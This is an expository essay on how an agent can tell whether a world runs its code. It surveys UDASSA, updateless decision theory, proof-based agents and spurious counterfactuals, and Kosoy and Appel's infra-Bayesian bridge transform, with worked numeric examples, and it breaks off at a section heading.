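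The comparison between a brain and a rock still holds despite this uncertainty because the gap is so large. The agent can't expect to be as confident when comparing two computers that both run its code. No program can exactly compute the prior or Kolmogorov complexity, and Finney also doesn't know how well a limited amount of computing could approximate the prior.

### Why Wei Dai gave it up

In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) argues that even the right weights can be useless for a decision. In Dai's example, a mad scientist has uploaded your mind to a computer and will support your family if you win a game. The scientist rolls a ten-sided die, makes 90 more copies of you if it lands on 0, and then asks whether it landed on 0. If the copies were made, all 91 of you give the same answer.

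The ten outcomes are equally likely, and there are 91 copies of you if the die shows 0 and one if it shows anything else. If every copy has the same weight, you should be 91% confident that the die shows 0. But answering "no" supports your family in nine cases out of ten, so Dai would answer "no".

Finney replies that the argument proves too much. If the copies lived apart for days and became 91 different people, it would seem compelling that you are probably one of them. You would still answer "no" for your family's sake, so the game can't show that the 91% is mistaken. Dai agrees that the figure is intuitively appealing, but asks why we should calculate it if we then ignore it. The choice should depend on the weight of the outcomes it affects.

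This is an argument against using the weights as odds for every bet. It doesn't affect the comparison between brains and rocks, so an agent could keep the short extraction program as a test of where it is and drop the random draw.

Dai's other reasons concern the prior itself. In posts republished in 2019 as *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, Dai objects that there are infinitely many universal computers, that we don't even know what a reason for preferring one would look like, and that programs cover only a small part of mathematics. In *is induction unformalizable?*, aliens offer to sell black boxes that decide whether any given program ever stops. The boxes pass every test, but an AI that protects Earth from fraud forbids the sale. It reasons by UDASSA, which gives such boxes no weight, so no evidence could change its mind. Finney concedes that we shouldn't base everything on the universal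 prior unless we are certain such devices can't exist.

Dai tried a replacement that weighs mathematical sets by the length of their descriptions, and found that it had much the same problems. Dai concluded that we don't need objective weights, since weights can express how much a person cares about each outcome, and went on to develop updateless decision theory along these lines. This solves the black hole problem, because people who see no reason to care more about the black hole's neighbours can choose other weights. But whether a rock contains the agent then depends partly on what the agent cares about, so the criterion no longer meets Piccinini's requirement that computation be a matter of fact.

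### Starting from the observer

*Law without law* (Müller, 2019) does not assume an external world at the start. It represents an observer's state as a finite string of bits that includes everything in the observer's memory, conscious or not. Its single postulate is that universal induction determines what any observer sees next. If the present state is x, the next state is y with probability P(y | x), which is high when an outside reasoner who knew x completely would predict y. Roughly, the easier it is to compress y given x, the more likely y is.

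These are chances, not beliefs. In Müller's example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table is very likely to be falling in its next state, although it can't form an expectation about this.

Müller proves from this that it will seem to observers as if there were an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. Simple patterns in an observer's memory probably continue, for the same reason that the universal prior favours a lamp that keeps blinking. In UDASSA a world program is useful because it shortens the description of the observer, whereas for Müller the world is the regularity that observers find in their own states.

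When one observer watches another, two probabilities apply to what the watched observer will experience next. Suppose the physics of our world makes it almost certain that a simulated agent will next register a lit lamp. Universal induction over the agent's own state may give a lit lamp a much lower probability. Müller proves that the two probabilities agree in the long run, which is how an objective reality emerges. In extreme cases they disagree, and Müller calls the watched observers "probabilistic zombies". What we see happening to a zombie is a poor guide to what an observer in its state should expect. Deciding whether a simulation of an agent is really the agent then requires estimating how compressible the simulated states are.

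*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (Caroline Jones and Müller, 2026) explains why a complete physical description might not be enough. It is the basis for the principle that, for some experiments, our physical theories give no joint probabilities for what all the agents involved will observe. Müller calls this principle Restriction A in his slides, *Algorithmic idealism*. If only one agent is involved, it can't use its physics to predict its own next observation.

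In the slides' example, the physicist Wigner stands outside a closed laboratory in which Freya becomes two identical copies, one on each side of the room. He asks which side she is on, and the copy that answers more slowly is destroyed. Freya has no single position during the experiment because there are two of her, but Wigner, who doesn't know about the copying, treats her position as an unknown with one true value. Someone who knew everything about the laboratory would still not know which side Freya should have expected to see.

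UDASSA gives the weights of the two copies, but it weighs moments separately and doesn't specify which moment follows which. Finney leaves open whether you are first one moment and then another. Müller's theory gives the chance of each next state given the current one, so Freya can predict what she will observe without first locating herself in a world. An agent that only wants to predict its observations can therefore use this theory instead of a criterion for when a hypothesis runs its computation. But to choose an action, the agent must also know which parts of a world depend on what its code decides, and it can't learn this from the chance of its own next state.

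## A world program that calls the agent as a subroutine

After giving up UDASSA's weights, Wei Dai proposed that an agent could choose well without first working out where in the world it is. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats the agent as a program, S, that takes a string X, containing everything the agent remembers and perceives, and returns a string Y, the agent's decision. The world is also a program, P, which may call S as a subroutine. If P calls S on X, S's output affects what P does afterwards, so S should return the output that makes P turn out best.

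The agent usually doesn't know which program its world is. Dai therefore gives it a list of world programs and a utility function U, which rates every combination E of their execution histories. For each possible output Y, the agent estimates the probability M(E | Y) that the histories would be E if S returned Y. It then returns the Y that maximizes

the sum over all E of M(E | Y) × U(E).

The probabilities come from a "mathematical intuition" component, which Dai leaves unspecified. The consequences of Y are mathematical facts that the agent may not have time to work out.

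This became known as updateless decision theory, because the agent never rules out worlds based on what it observes. When the lamp comes on, an ordinary Bayesian agent rules out the worlds in which the lamp would have stayed dark. Dai's agent instead asks what S should return for the input "lamp on". A world that never calls S on that input and doesn't otherwise depend on the answer turns out the same whatever S returns, so it can't affect the choice.

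In One Button Per World, for example, the agent doesn't press the button if both worlds call S, since the possible loss in world 2 outweighs the gain in world 1. If only world 1 calls S, world 2 adds the same amount whether or not the agent presses, and pressing is better by half a unit.

Dai shows that such an agent can still learn. Balls are drawn without replacement from an urn that holds five red and five white balls. S must state the probability that the next ball is red, and is scored on accuracy. S's answer after one red ball affects only the runs in which the first ball was red. In 4/9 of those runs the second ball is red too, so S should answer 4/9, just as a Bayesian would.

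### Three ways to write the same world

Dai's agent still has to find the places where P depends on S. Suppose that S returns "press" or "wait", and that a press is worth 10 and waiting 5. The program T is S as another programmer might have written it, with different variable names and the steps in a different order, and it always returns the same output as S. Here are three world programs:

```
def by_name():
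    if S() == "press": return 10
    else: return 5

def rewritten():
    if T() == "press": return 10
    else: return 5

def constant():
    if "press" == "press": return 10
    else: return 5
```

Searching a world's text for a call to S or for S's code is not a reliable test of whether the world contains S. The test correctly accepts `by_name` and correctly rejects `constant`, which has "press" written into it and would return 10 even if S waited. But it wrongly rejects `rewritten`, whose result depends on S's decision just as much as the result of `by_name` does. If S waits, so does T, and the world returns 5. The test also wrongly accepts a world that stores S's code on a disk and never runs it.

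A better test might ignore variable names, but it would still miss a version of S that uses a different algorithm, or one built from patterns in a cellular automaton. No test can identify every version of S, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always return the same output.

An agent that misses one instance of its own computation can do worse than one that misses all of them. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, considers a world that calls the agent once by name and once as a differently written equivalent, which serves as the predictor in Newcomb's problem. An agent that identifies itself by matching code believes it controls only the call by name. In the discussion of *A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev, 2012), Vladimir Slepnev mentions the same mistake in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose players S and T each get 2 if both cooperate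 and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If S takes T's move as fixed, defecting always earns S 1 more than cooperating. T reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 instead of 2.

### Proofs instead of a location

Nesov points out that even `by_name` contains nothing that S could vary. If we replace the call with S's code, we get a program without parameters, and its text determines its output. If S in fact presses, that output is 10, the same as for `constant`. The two worlds differ in what S can prove about them before it decides.

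Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, turns this into an algorithm. S searches through all proofs up to some length for theorems of the form

if S() = a, then P() = u.

It then takes the theorem with the highest u and returns the corresponding a. For the three worlds, it finds:

| World | If S presses | If S waits | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `by_name` | 10 | 5 | The text of the world |
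| `rewritten` | 10 | 5 | Also a proof that S and T always agree |
| `constant` | 10 | 10 | The text of the world |

S does not need to locate itself in the world. Nesov calls this ambient control and writes that "a priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere", since the agent itself has to work out how it affects the world.

Half of these theorems have a false premise, because S returns only one of its two outputs. In logic, an "if … then" statement with a false premise is true regardless of its conclusion. Slepnev argues that the algorithm works anyway, because when S acts on a theorem it makes that theorem's premise true, so the theorem has to give the correct payoff. If S could derive a contradiction from "S presses", it could prove that pressing earns a billion. It would then press, and the proof system would have proved something false.

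This criterion handles rocks easily, because the output of a world of rocks is provably the same whatever S returns, and no mapping from the rocks to S's states can change that. It handles the punched card just as easily. In the earlier bet with nine replays, S can prove that accepting loses units overall, so it refuses without having to decide whether a replay is an instance of itself.

But whether a world depends on S is separate from whether it runs S. A mathematician might deduce from S's code that S will press, and act on this without executing the code. A computer might also run S with its output cable unplugged, so that its output affects nothing outside the computer. S can ignore that computer when it chooses an action, but agents like Ogren's can't, because they care about which computations the universe runs. Dai's utility function could in principle take the unplugged computer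 into account, since it rates whole execution histories. But someone would first have to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program's execution, which Dai lists as a major open problem.

The verdict also depends on what the agent can prove. If T is spread over a million cells and the proof that it agrees with S is longer than the search allows, S will treat the world like `constant`. An agent with more time would reach a different verdict about the same world. This is hard to reconcile with Piccinini's requirement that computation be a matter of fact, although requiring only that some proof exists would make the criterion objective.

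### Proofs that make themselves true

Unfortunately, if S presses, then "If S waits, then `by_name` returns a million" is provable just because its premise is false. A long enough proof can list every step of S's run and show that S did not wait. S can't find this proof while it is still deciding, because the proof is longer than the run, but there are shorter ones.

Suppose S proves that if it presses it gets 0, and that if it waits it gets 5. It therefore waits, which makes the first theorem true because its premise, "S presses", is false. Researchers call such a theorem a spurious counterfactual, and this example the five-and-ten problem. Benson-Tilsen derives the spurious proof in full in *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014). S reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first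 one it can prove. Suppose it tries 5 first for waiting and 0 first for pressing.

1. The text of `by_name` shows that waiting yields 5, so S keeps 5 for waiting.
2. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that S waits. It then also proves that S doesn't press, and therefore that if S presses, the world returns 0.
3. S tries 0 first for pressing, so it keeps 0. It compares 5 with 0 and waits.
4. So if there is a proof that S waits, S waits. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves this conditional statement.
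5. Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X", it also proves X. It therefore proves that S waits.

By steps 2 and 3, S then finds the proof that pressing yields 0, so it settles for 5 although 10 was available. Every proof involved is valid. The loss results from S knowing the order of its own search, which step 3 requires.

A search can find a spurious proof first by accident. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes a world program that does a long calculation before it returns 10. The genuine proof about that payoff has to follow the calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore reach the spurious one first. An agent that collects every proof up to a large enough limit would also find the genuine one and choose correctly, but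 its designer cannot tell from the world program how large is enough.

The standard fix is a rule of Nesov's called playing chicken with the universe. Before S compares payoffs, it checks whether there is a proof that it will not take some action, and if there is, it takes that action at once. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) proves that this works for simple worlds. Suppose there were a spurious proof that pressing yields 0. There is also a proof that pressing yields 10, and the two together prove that S doesn't press. The rule would then make S press, so the proof system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system proves only truths, the spurious proof doesn't exist.

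This version needs an oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any statement has a proof. Slepnev later found a version without one. S stops as soon as it has a proof for every action and notes the length L of the longest. It then searches for proofs that it will not take a given action, up to a length of about 10^L. This protects S from a spurious proof unless that proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one.

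Benson-Tilsen calls the rule unappealing because the agent undermines its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear whether an agent able to rewrite its code would keep it. The rule is also hard to carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. But for agents that search in a known order, Benson-Tilsen proves that only one order guarantees the best action, which is to try the highest possible payoff first for every action. This amounts to the same rule, because if S could prove that it won't press, it could also prove that pressing earns the maximum, and it would press.

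Even then, a provable "if … then" statement may not describe what would really happen. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world where, in terms of the button, waiting yields 5, and pressing yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent presses only if Peano arithmetic proves that pressing yields 10. If the agent presses, that proof exists, and Peano arithmetic can verify that the agent presses because of it. So Peano arithmetic proves that the world returns 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But Gödel showed that only an inconsistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, so the world returns 0.

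This reasoning is a proof in Peano arithmetic that pressing yields 0, so the agent waits, although Peano arithmetic is consistent and pressing would have earned 10. Adding the chicken rule doesn't help, because the argument doesn't show that the agent will not press. Few worlds have payoffs that depend on the consistency of arithmetic, but the example shows that the criterion can fail even when S makes no mistake.

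### Scoring programs by what the universe would do with them

The agent described so far is given its world program, or a list of them, from the start. Vanessa Kosoy combined provable dependence with the universal prior so that an agent could learn which universe it is in. Kosoy started from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. AIXI gets the top score, but nothing in the environment can damage it or change its program.

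Kosoy (2013), in *Intelligence metrics and decision theories*, instead treats the agent's program as a feature of the universe, such as the contents of a computer's memory at a certain time. Evidential decision theory would score a program q by the expected utility of the universes that contain q, which rewards q for being common in high-utility universes even if q does nothing to raise their utility. Causal decision theory would imagine a miracle that writes q into the memory without changing the past, but this ignores everything else in the universe that depends on the same program.

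Kosoy's *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014) keeps each hypothesis fixed and asks a logical question about it. If H is a program that computes a whole universe, the score is

I(q) = the average over H of E[utility of H's universe | "the agent's program in H's universe is q"].

For most H the statement in quotation marks is false, so conditioning on it requires a way to be unsure about mathematics. Kosoy uses a method proposed by Benja Fallenstein. A fair coin toss decides whether each mathematical statement counts as true, so every statement starts with probability ½. We then condition on the tosses containing no contradiction that a proof of length D or less could reveal. As D, the depth of analysis, increases, provable statements eventually reach probability 1.

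Kosoy sets D as high as possible without refuting the statement that the agent's program is q. This gives the right values for the button, because the proofs that pressing yields 10 and waiting yields 5 are short, while proving what S does takes much longer. Like the chicken rule, this limit on D keeps the analysis from ruling out an action, in this case by stopping it early.

An agent also needs some initial idea of its own hardware, which Kosoy calls the innate model. It might specify a computer with sensory registers that can change in any way. A hypothesis of L bits that agrees with the innate model for d steps gets the weight

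2^-L × (1 − e^(−d/τ)),

where τ is a number that sets how long the agent expects its innate model to hold. If τ is 1,000, a hypothesis that breaks with the model after one step keeps 0.1% of its usual weight, and one that agrees for 1,000 steps keeps 63%. Kosoy conjectures that there is a critical value of τ above which the agent can build on what it already knows, since an agent that can't trust its own mind at all can't deduce anything.

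In this formula, a decoder reads the agent's program from a specified part of the universe, so a designer still has to write a small bridge rule by hand. Kosoy soon found a more serious problem. If the innate model describes a human brain down to its particles, and the agent discovers that it is really a cruder simulation, the agent loses its grounds for trusting its own reasoning. Kosoy's revised metric, published in March 2014, therefore uses two universes. In the ideal universe, the agent's hardware always works as designed. The physical universe comes from the plain universal prior, with no innate model. The two are connected only by what the agent's program in the ideal universe logically implies about the physical one, so the metric no longer needs a decoder to find the agent in the physical universe.

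Both metrics rate a program by how well the universe would turn out if the agent ran it. They don't identify which computations a given universe runs. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* later addressed that question directly, using joint hypotheses about computations and physical states.

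## A one-bit program: how the bridge transform works

In 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism. In a 2022 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained informally that a universe runs a program if it would look different had the program's output been different. If 7 × 9 were 16, a calculator that multiplies 7 by 9 would show 16, but a rock would stay the same. The infra-Bayesian criterion needs neither a mapping between physical and abstract states nor a search for proofs.

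Since 7 × 9 can't be 16, the criterion needs a way to represent false mathematics. It must also represent an agent that doesn't know which mathematics is true.

### Programs and physics in one belief

A computational universe is a list that gives one output for every program under consideration, and Γ is the set of all such lists. With three programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has 2³ = 8 members, and only one of them gets every output right. Every list also gives outputs for programs that never stop. Kosoy regards this as harmless, because no observation could contradict the made-up outputs.

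Φ is the set of physical states, each of which completely describes a possible world. In one example from *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Φ is the set of all histories of a black-and-white cellular automaton that runs for T steps on an N × N grid. Each hypothesis may use its own Φ, so one can describe the world in terms of particles and another in terms of cells.

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. If you run a program whose output you don't know, you also don't know what number will appear on the screen, but you know that the two will match. The criterion uses only connections of this kind, so the hypothesis doesn't need to mention the agent or specify which objects are computers.

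### Sets instead of single distributions

An ordinary Bayesian would express this joint belief as one probability distribution. Kosoy and Appel use a set of distributions, as in their earlier theory, infra-Bayesianism, which deals with worlds that match none of an agent's hypotheses. In the interview, Kosoy and Filan discuss an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a regular pattern, and the agent has no idea what determines the bits on odd days. A Bayesian agent might treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses. If two thirds of them are zeros, all of its hypotheses are wrong, and it may fail to learn the even-day pattern too.

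An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a distribution for every way the odd bits might behave, without ranking them. This is called Knightian uncertainty. The agent judges each plan by its highest expected loss over the set and chooses the plan for which that loss is lowest. This suits an agent too small to model its whole world.

The members of these sets are called contributions. A contribution gives each possibility a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to at most 1, so it is a probability distribution from which some weight may be missing. A physicalist hypothesis Θ is a set of contributions over the pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x a physical state. The set has to meet four conditions:

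- It contains at least one complete distribution, with weights that add up to 1.
- It is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members.
- It is closed, so it contains the limit of any sequence of its members.
- It is downward closed, so if it contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution with smaller weights.

The smaller contributions don't change the agent's choices as long as losses are never negative, because removing weight can't raise the worst case. They are included because the criterion works by removing weight.

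Suppose the only program outputs 0 or 1, so that Γ = {0, 1}, and the only physical fact is whether a lamp is dark or lit. The lamp depends on the program, but not reliably:

| | Dark | Lit |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An agent that knows nothing about the output puts some weight q on output 1, but has no view about which q between 0 and 1 is right. Its hypothesis therefore contains a distribution for every q, along with all smaller contributions:

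| | Dark | Lit |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0 | 0.7 × (1 − q) | 0.3 × (1 − q) |
| Output 1 | 0.4 × q | 0.6 × q |

### The definition

The bridge transform takes Θ and returns a set of contributions, written Br(Θ), over triples (y, α, x). The new item, α, is the set of computational universes that the physical state x leaves open. With a one-bit program, α can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. If α is {0, 1}, the physical state fits both outputs and the program is unrealized. If α is {0} or {1}, the physical state fixes the output and the program is realized.

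A contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions.

1. **Consistency.** θ gives weight only to triples in which y is in α, because the true output has to be among those that the physical state leaves open.
2. **Reshuffling.** For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where

θₛ(y′, x) = the sum of θ(y, α, x) over all y and α with s(y) = y′ and y′ ∈ α.

To apply the reshuffling condition, we replace every y with s(y) and leave α and x unchanged. We delete the weight of any triple whose new y is no longer in α. Then we drop α from the triples, and the result must be a contribution in Θ.

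The condition checks whether α is too large. If we put both 0 and 1 into α, we claim that the program could output either without any difference to the physical state. So if we change the output from 0 to 1 and keep the physical state the same, the result should still be possible under Θ. If it isn't, α should have been smaller.

### How much weight can "unrealized" get?

Let u(dark) be the total weight that θ gives to triples with α = {0, 1} and a dark lamp, and define u(lit) in the same way. To find the limit on u(dark), we use the function that turns every output into 0. It deletes none of this weight, since 0 is in {0, 1}, and moves all of it to the pair (0, dark). No contribution in Θ gives that pair more than 0.7, so u(dark) is at most 0.7. The function that turns every output into 1 moves the same weight to (1, dark), where the most that Θ allows is 0.4. Both limits apply, so u(dark)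 is at most 0.4. For the lit lamp, the two limits are 0.3 and 0.6, so u(lit) is at most 0.3. The program can therefore be unrealized with a weight of at most

0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* uses this argument for any two distributions, and also constructs a contribution that reaches the limit. For the lamp, it looks like this:

| Output | α | Lamp | Weight | If every output becomes 1 |
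|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} | Dark | 0.4 | Moves to (1, dark) |
| 0 | {0, 1} | Lit | 0.3 | Moves to (1, lit) |
| 0 | {0} | Dark | 0.3 | Deleted |

Changing every output to 1 puts 0.4 on (1, dark) and 0.3 on (1, lit). Θ allows up to 0.4 and 0.6 when q is 1, so the contribution passes. Changing every output to 0 leaves the contribution as it was, with 0.7 on (0, dark) and 0.3 on (0, lit), which Θ allows when q is 0. Because all the weight starts on output 0, keeping the outputs gives the same result as changing them all to 0, and swapping them gives the same result as changing them all to 1.

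The remaining 0.3 is the total variation distance between the two rows of lamp probabilities, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. Here that event is a dark lamp, with probability 0.7 in one row and 0.4 in the other. In general, if the distance is d, "unrealized" gets probability at most 1 − d. If the output makes no difference to the physical state, d is 0 and the program may be entirely unrealized. If the two outputs never lead to the same physical state, d is 1 and the program is certainly realized.

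We can also read the 0.3 as the smallest fraction of the time that a device must run the program to produce these probabilities. Suppose a device runs the program 30% of the time and shows the output, leaving the lamp dark for 0 and lighting it for 1. The rest of the time it doesn't run the program and lights the lamp with probability 3/7. The lamp is then dark with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 if the output is 0, and 0.4 if it is 1, as required. A device that ran the program less often couldn't match these probabilities, because the output affects the lamp only when the program runs, so the two probabilities would differ by less than 0.3.

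### Why one distribution makes every program run

The calculation depends on the agent's ignorance of q. If the agent is instead certain that the program outputs 0, Θ contains a single complete distribution, with 0.7 on (0, dark) and 0.3 on (0, lit), and the contributions smaller than it. If any weight had α = {0, 1}, changing every output to 1 would move that weight to (1, dark) or (1, lit), where Θ allows no weight. So α is always {0}, and the program is certainly realized, whether the lamp is dark or lit.

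If a fair coin replaces certainty, so that q is exactly ½, the program is still realized in every complete distribution in Br(Θ). Θ allows 0.35 on (0, dark) and 0.2 on (1, dark), and a complete distribution has to match these figures because leaving the outputs alone is one of the reshufflings. If part of the 0.35 had α = {0, 1}, turning every output into 1 would add that part to the 0.2 already on (1, dark), which is more than Θ allows. Only contributions with some weight missing can leave the program unrealized.

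The same argument works for any number of programs and any single distribution. An agent with ordinary probabilities would have to conclude that every program runs in every world, even worlds containing only rocks, so the triviality worry would return. With Knightian uncertainty, the bridge transform compares the lamp with the distribution for q = 1 when every output becomes 1, and with the distribution for q = 0 when every output becomes 0. Each distribution has room for the whole weight of the overlap.

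An agent has a natural reason to be uncertain in this way about its own program, because it has not yet decided what to do. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives its toy agent complete Knightian uncertainty over its own policy. The paper then uses the bridge transform to work out which copies of the agent exist in a quantum world and what they have observed.

### Finer descriptions

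If we drop α from every contribution in Br(Θ), we get Θ back. So the transform adds beliefs about which facts are realized and leaves the agent's other beliefs unchanged.

We can use the bridge transform to show that some computations are definitely realized, but never to rule out that a computation is realized. When the output is 0, we can always move weight from {0, 1} to {0}, because a smaller α causes more deletions and so leaves a smaller contribution, which Θ also contains. In the lamp example, Br(Θ) also contains the distribution in which α is always {0}, so the program is realized with a probability of at least 0.3 and possibly 1.

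Kosoy and Appel accept this because a description of the world can always turn out to be incomplete. Kosoy told Filan that even quantum fields might rest on something smaller that runs programs. Suppose the lamp belongs to a device that always runs the program, stores the output in a register, and then lights the lamp with probability 0.3 or 0.6. If Φ contains only the lamp, the limit on "unrealized" is 0.7. If Φ also contains the register, the two outputs never lead to the same physical state and the limit is 0. Similarly, a computer that runs the program with its output cable unplugged realizes the program in its memory, but an agent whose Φ covers only the world outside the computer can't tell.

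More data can have the same effect as a finer description. Suppose the lamp flashes ten times, and each time it is lit with the same probability as before, independently of the other flashes. If Φ contains all sequences of ten flashes, the limit falls from 0.7 to about 0.32.

Kosoy and Appel prove that a finer description never makes the resulting belief less specific. If we apply the transform to the register and the lamp and then forget the register, we get a belief at least as specific as if we had looked only at the lamp. Extra detail adds nothing if it depends on the program only through what the description already covers. For example, we learn no more about the output from a photograph of the lamp than from the lamp itself.

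When learning narrows an agent's hypothesis to a smaller set of contributions, the transform becomes smaller too. Whatever was definitely realized therefore stays definitely realized, and learning can only add to the list.

Because the verdict is one-sided, such an agent can never want a computation not to run. This awkward consequence is called the monotonicity principle, and Kosoy has since devised a "conservative" transform that avoids it.

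### Facts about several programs

With more than one program, α can also record how the programs' outputs are related. Suppose there are two one-bit programs and the lamp is lit exactly when their outputs differ. If it is dark, the physical state leaves 00 and 11 open, so it fixes that the outputs are the same without fixing either one. A single program with three possible outputs can also be partly realized, for instance if the physical state rules out 2 but not 0 or 1.

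Kosoy and Appel prove that if one program's output follows from another's, we can leave the first program out of Γ, apply the transform and add it back afterwards with the same result. If the agent's hypothesis includes the fact that the rewritten program T always gives the same output as S, every physical state that realizes S also realizes T. So the transform can recognize a version of the agent's code that a text search would miss, but only if the agent knows that the two versions agree. It also treats merge sort and insertion sort as a single computation, because it compares outputs and not steps.

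The transform is also idempotent, which means that applying it a second time adds nothing. If we discard the original physical states and treat α itself as the physical state, as if the world consisted only of a record of which facts it fixes, the transform returns the same α or a smaller one, which the one-sided verdict always allows. This is reassuring, because α is supposed to contain everything that physics fixes about computations.

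Kosoy and Appel say the definition is justified mainly by properties like these, more than by its intuitive meaning. That is a reasonable way to choose a definition, but other definitions may share the properties. One of the open tasks Ogren lists is to find a set of properties that only one transform satisfies.

### The rock

The following calculation is not from Kosoy and Appel. It only applies their definition to a rock in the morning sun. Suppose the rock warms quickly with probability 0.9 and slowly with probability 0.1, whatever the program outputs:

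| | Quickly | Slowly |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Limit on "unrealized" | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The limits add up to 1, so the program may be entirely unrealized. The same is true of any program whose output makes no difference to the rock, including the agent's own code for every observation it could make. The rock, like anything else, might still run the code at some finer level, but the hypothesis doesn't guarantee it.

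Adding Putnam's labels to Φ doesn't change the result, because they could depend on the program's output only through the rock's state, which doesn't depend on it. The labels would realize the program only if they varied with its output, for instance because somebody ran the program to write them.

The bridge transform treats some of the earlier cases differently from Chalmers and Finney. A card punched from a run of the program realizes the program, even though the replay device has no unused states, because the holes would have been different if the output had been different. If someone punches the same holes at random, the card doesn't realize the program. Finney's test counted a disk that holds the agent's code in a world where nobody runs it, but the bridge transform doesn't, because the text on the disk is the same whatever the code would output.

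The transform determines whether the whole physical state realizes a program, but not where in that state the computation happens. Suppose a working computer sits beside the rock and gets slightly hotter if the output is 1. The heat reaches the rock, so a sufficiently detailed description of the rock alone would realize the program. This result is odd if we want to know whether the rock is a computer. It matters less for the agent, because the world does run the program, even if not in the rock.

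However, the size of the temperature difference doesn't matter. If the rock would be at exactly one temperature for output 0 and a billionth of a degree warmer for output 1, the two states never overlap and the program is certainly realized, but if the temperatures are equal, it may be entirely unrealized. Kosoy and Appel note that these jumps occur when Φ is continuous, whereas for finite sets a small change in the hypothesis changes the transform only slightly.

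### Is realization a matter of fact?

The hypothesis plays the role that the mapping played in earlier criteria, and it raises a similar worry. If a fact about computations holds in every contribution in Θ, it also holds in every α in the transform, so it counts as realized. In the lamp example, an agent that doesn't know the program's output concludes that the program may be unrealized with a weight of up to 0.7. An agent that knows the output is 0 concludes that the program is certainly realized. The lamp is the same in both cases, so realization seems to depend on what each agent knows.

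Kosoy and Appel raise this objection and tentatively answer it. The second agent is part of the physical world, so its knowledge that the output is 0 is stored somewhere in its brain or memory, which would presumably be different if the output had been 1. So the agent who knows the answer realizes the program, even if the lamp doesn't. The first agent would have to agree once its description of the world included the second agent. Kosoy and Appel conclude that realization may be objective in some sense after all, and suggest building a formal theory of it.

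Ogren builds the same idea into the definition of what an agent may believe. An agent can't be certain that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the world computes 7 × 9. It can still have partial knowledge. It might know from experience that a certain person would dislike being caught in a storm, even if nothing in the world has computed that person's exact response. It can know the response in full detail only if something has computed it.

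The answer works for knowledge that somebody has acquired, but a hypothesis can also contain facts that nobody in the hypothetical world knows. Ogren mentions the simplest case in a footnote, a world with only one possible physical state, which we can think of as a rock that never changes. If the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about a program with two outputs, the program may be unrealized in that world. If the agent's hypothesis includes the fact that the program gives the first output, the program is certainly realized, even though the rock is the same and nothing else in the world could store the output.

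The universal prior may not make such hypotheses unlikely. A hypothesis that adds a single fact about the agent's code needs many bits to specify the code, but a short program can run all other programs for as long as we like and list the outputs of those that stop. A rock together with that list is therefore a short hypothesis under which every computation on the list is realized. Kosoy and Appel have not settled on a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses, so it isn't clear how much weight this one would get.

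They have a partial reply for hypotheses that contain the agent in too many conditions to predict anything. Under such a hypothesis, everything happens whatever the agent does, so it usually has little influence on the agent's choices. This reduces the problem but doesn't make realization a matter of fact, because two hypotheses with exactly the same physics can still differ on whether a rock runs a program.

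## A red room and a green room: locating the agent with the bridge transform

The program behind the lamp took no input, but an agent's code takes the history of everything the agent has done and seen so far and returns the agent's next action. Kosoy and Appel write G for the code and h for the history, which is an alternating list of actions and observations. For any particular h, G(h) is a program without inputs, so Γ can contain it, and the bridge transform can determine whether the world realizes it.

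Kosoy explained to Filan how this leads to a prediction. An agent walks into a room, sees that it is red or green, and raises its left or right hand. Γ then has four members, one for each way of assigning a hand to each colour. Suppose that in some hypothesis, the hand the agent raises depends on G(red), and G(green) affects nothing. The world would be different if G(red) had returned the other hand, so the world realizes G(red), and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The hypothesis doesn't have to mention eyes, light or cameras, so no designer has to write a bridge rule.

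The agent needs its own source code for this. A program can get it by quining, a standard trick for writing programs that can access their own text. People don't know their own source code, but Kosoy doesn't see this as an obstacle to using the theory as advice. A person who follows the advice carries out a procedure, and that procedure can refer to its own text.

An agent usually has many weighted hypotheses, each with its own set of physical states, and it has to apply the transform to each one before averaging them. Suppose that under one hypothesis a lamp is lit exactly when G(red) returns "left", and under another exactly when it returns "right". Each hypothesis realizes G(red). But if the agent first averaged them with equal weights, the lamp would be lit half the time whatever G(red) returned, and the program might be entirely unrealized. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis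 separately, drop the physical states and then average the results.

### Copies with false memories

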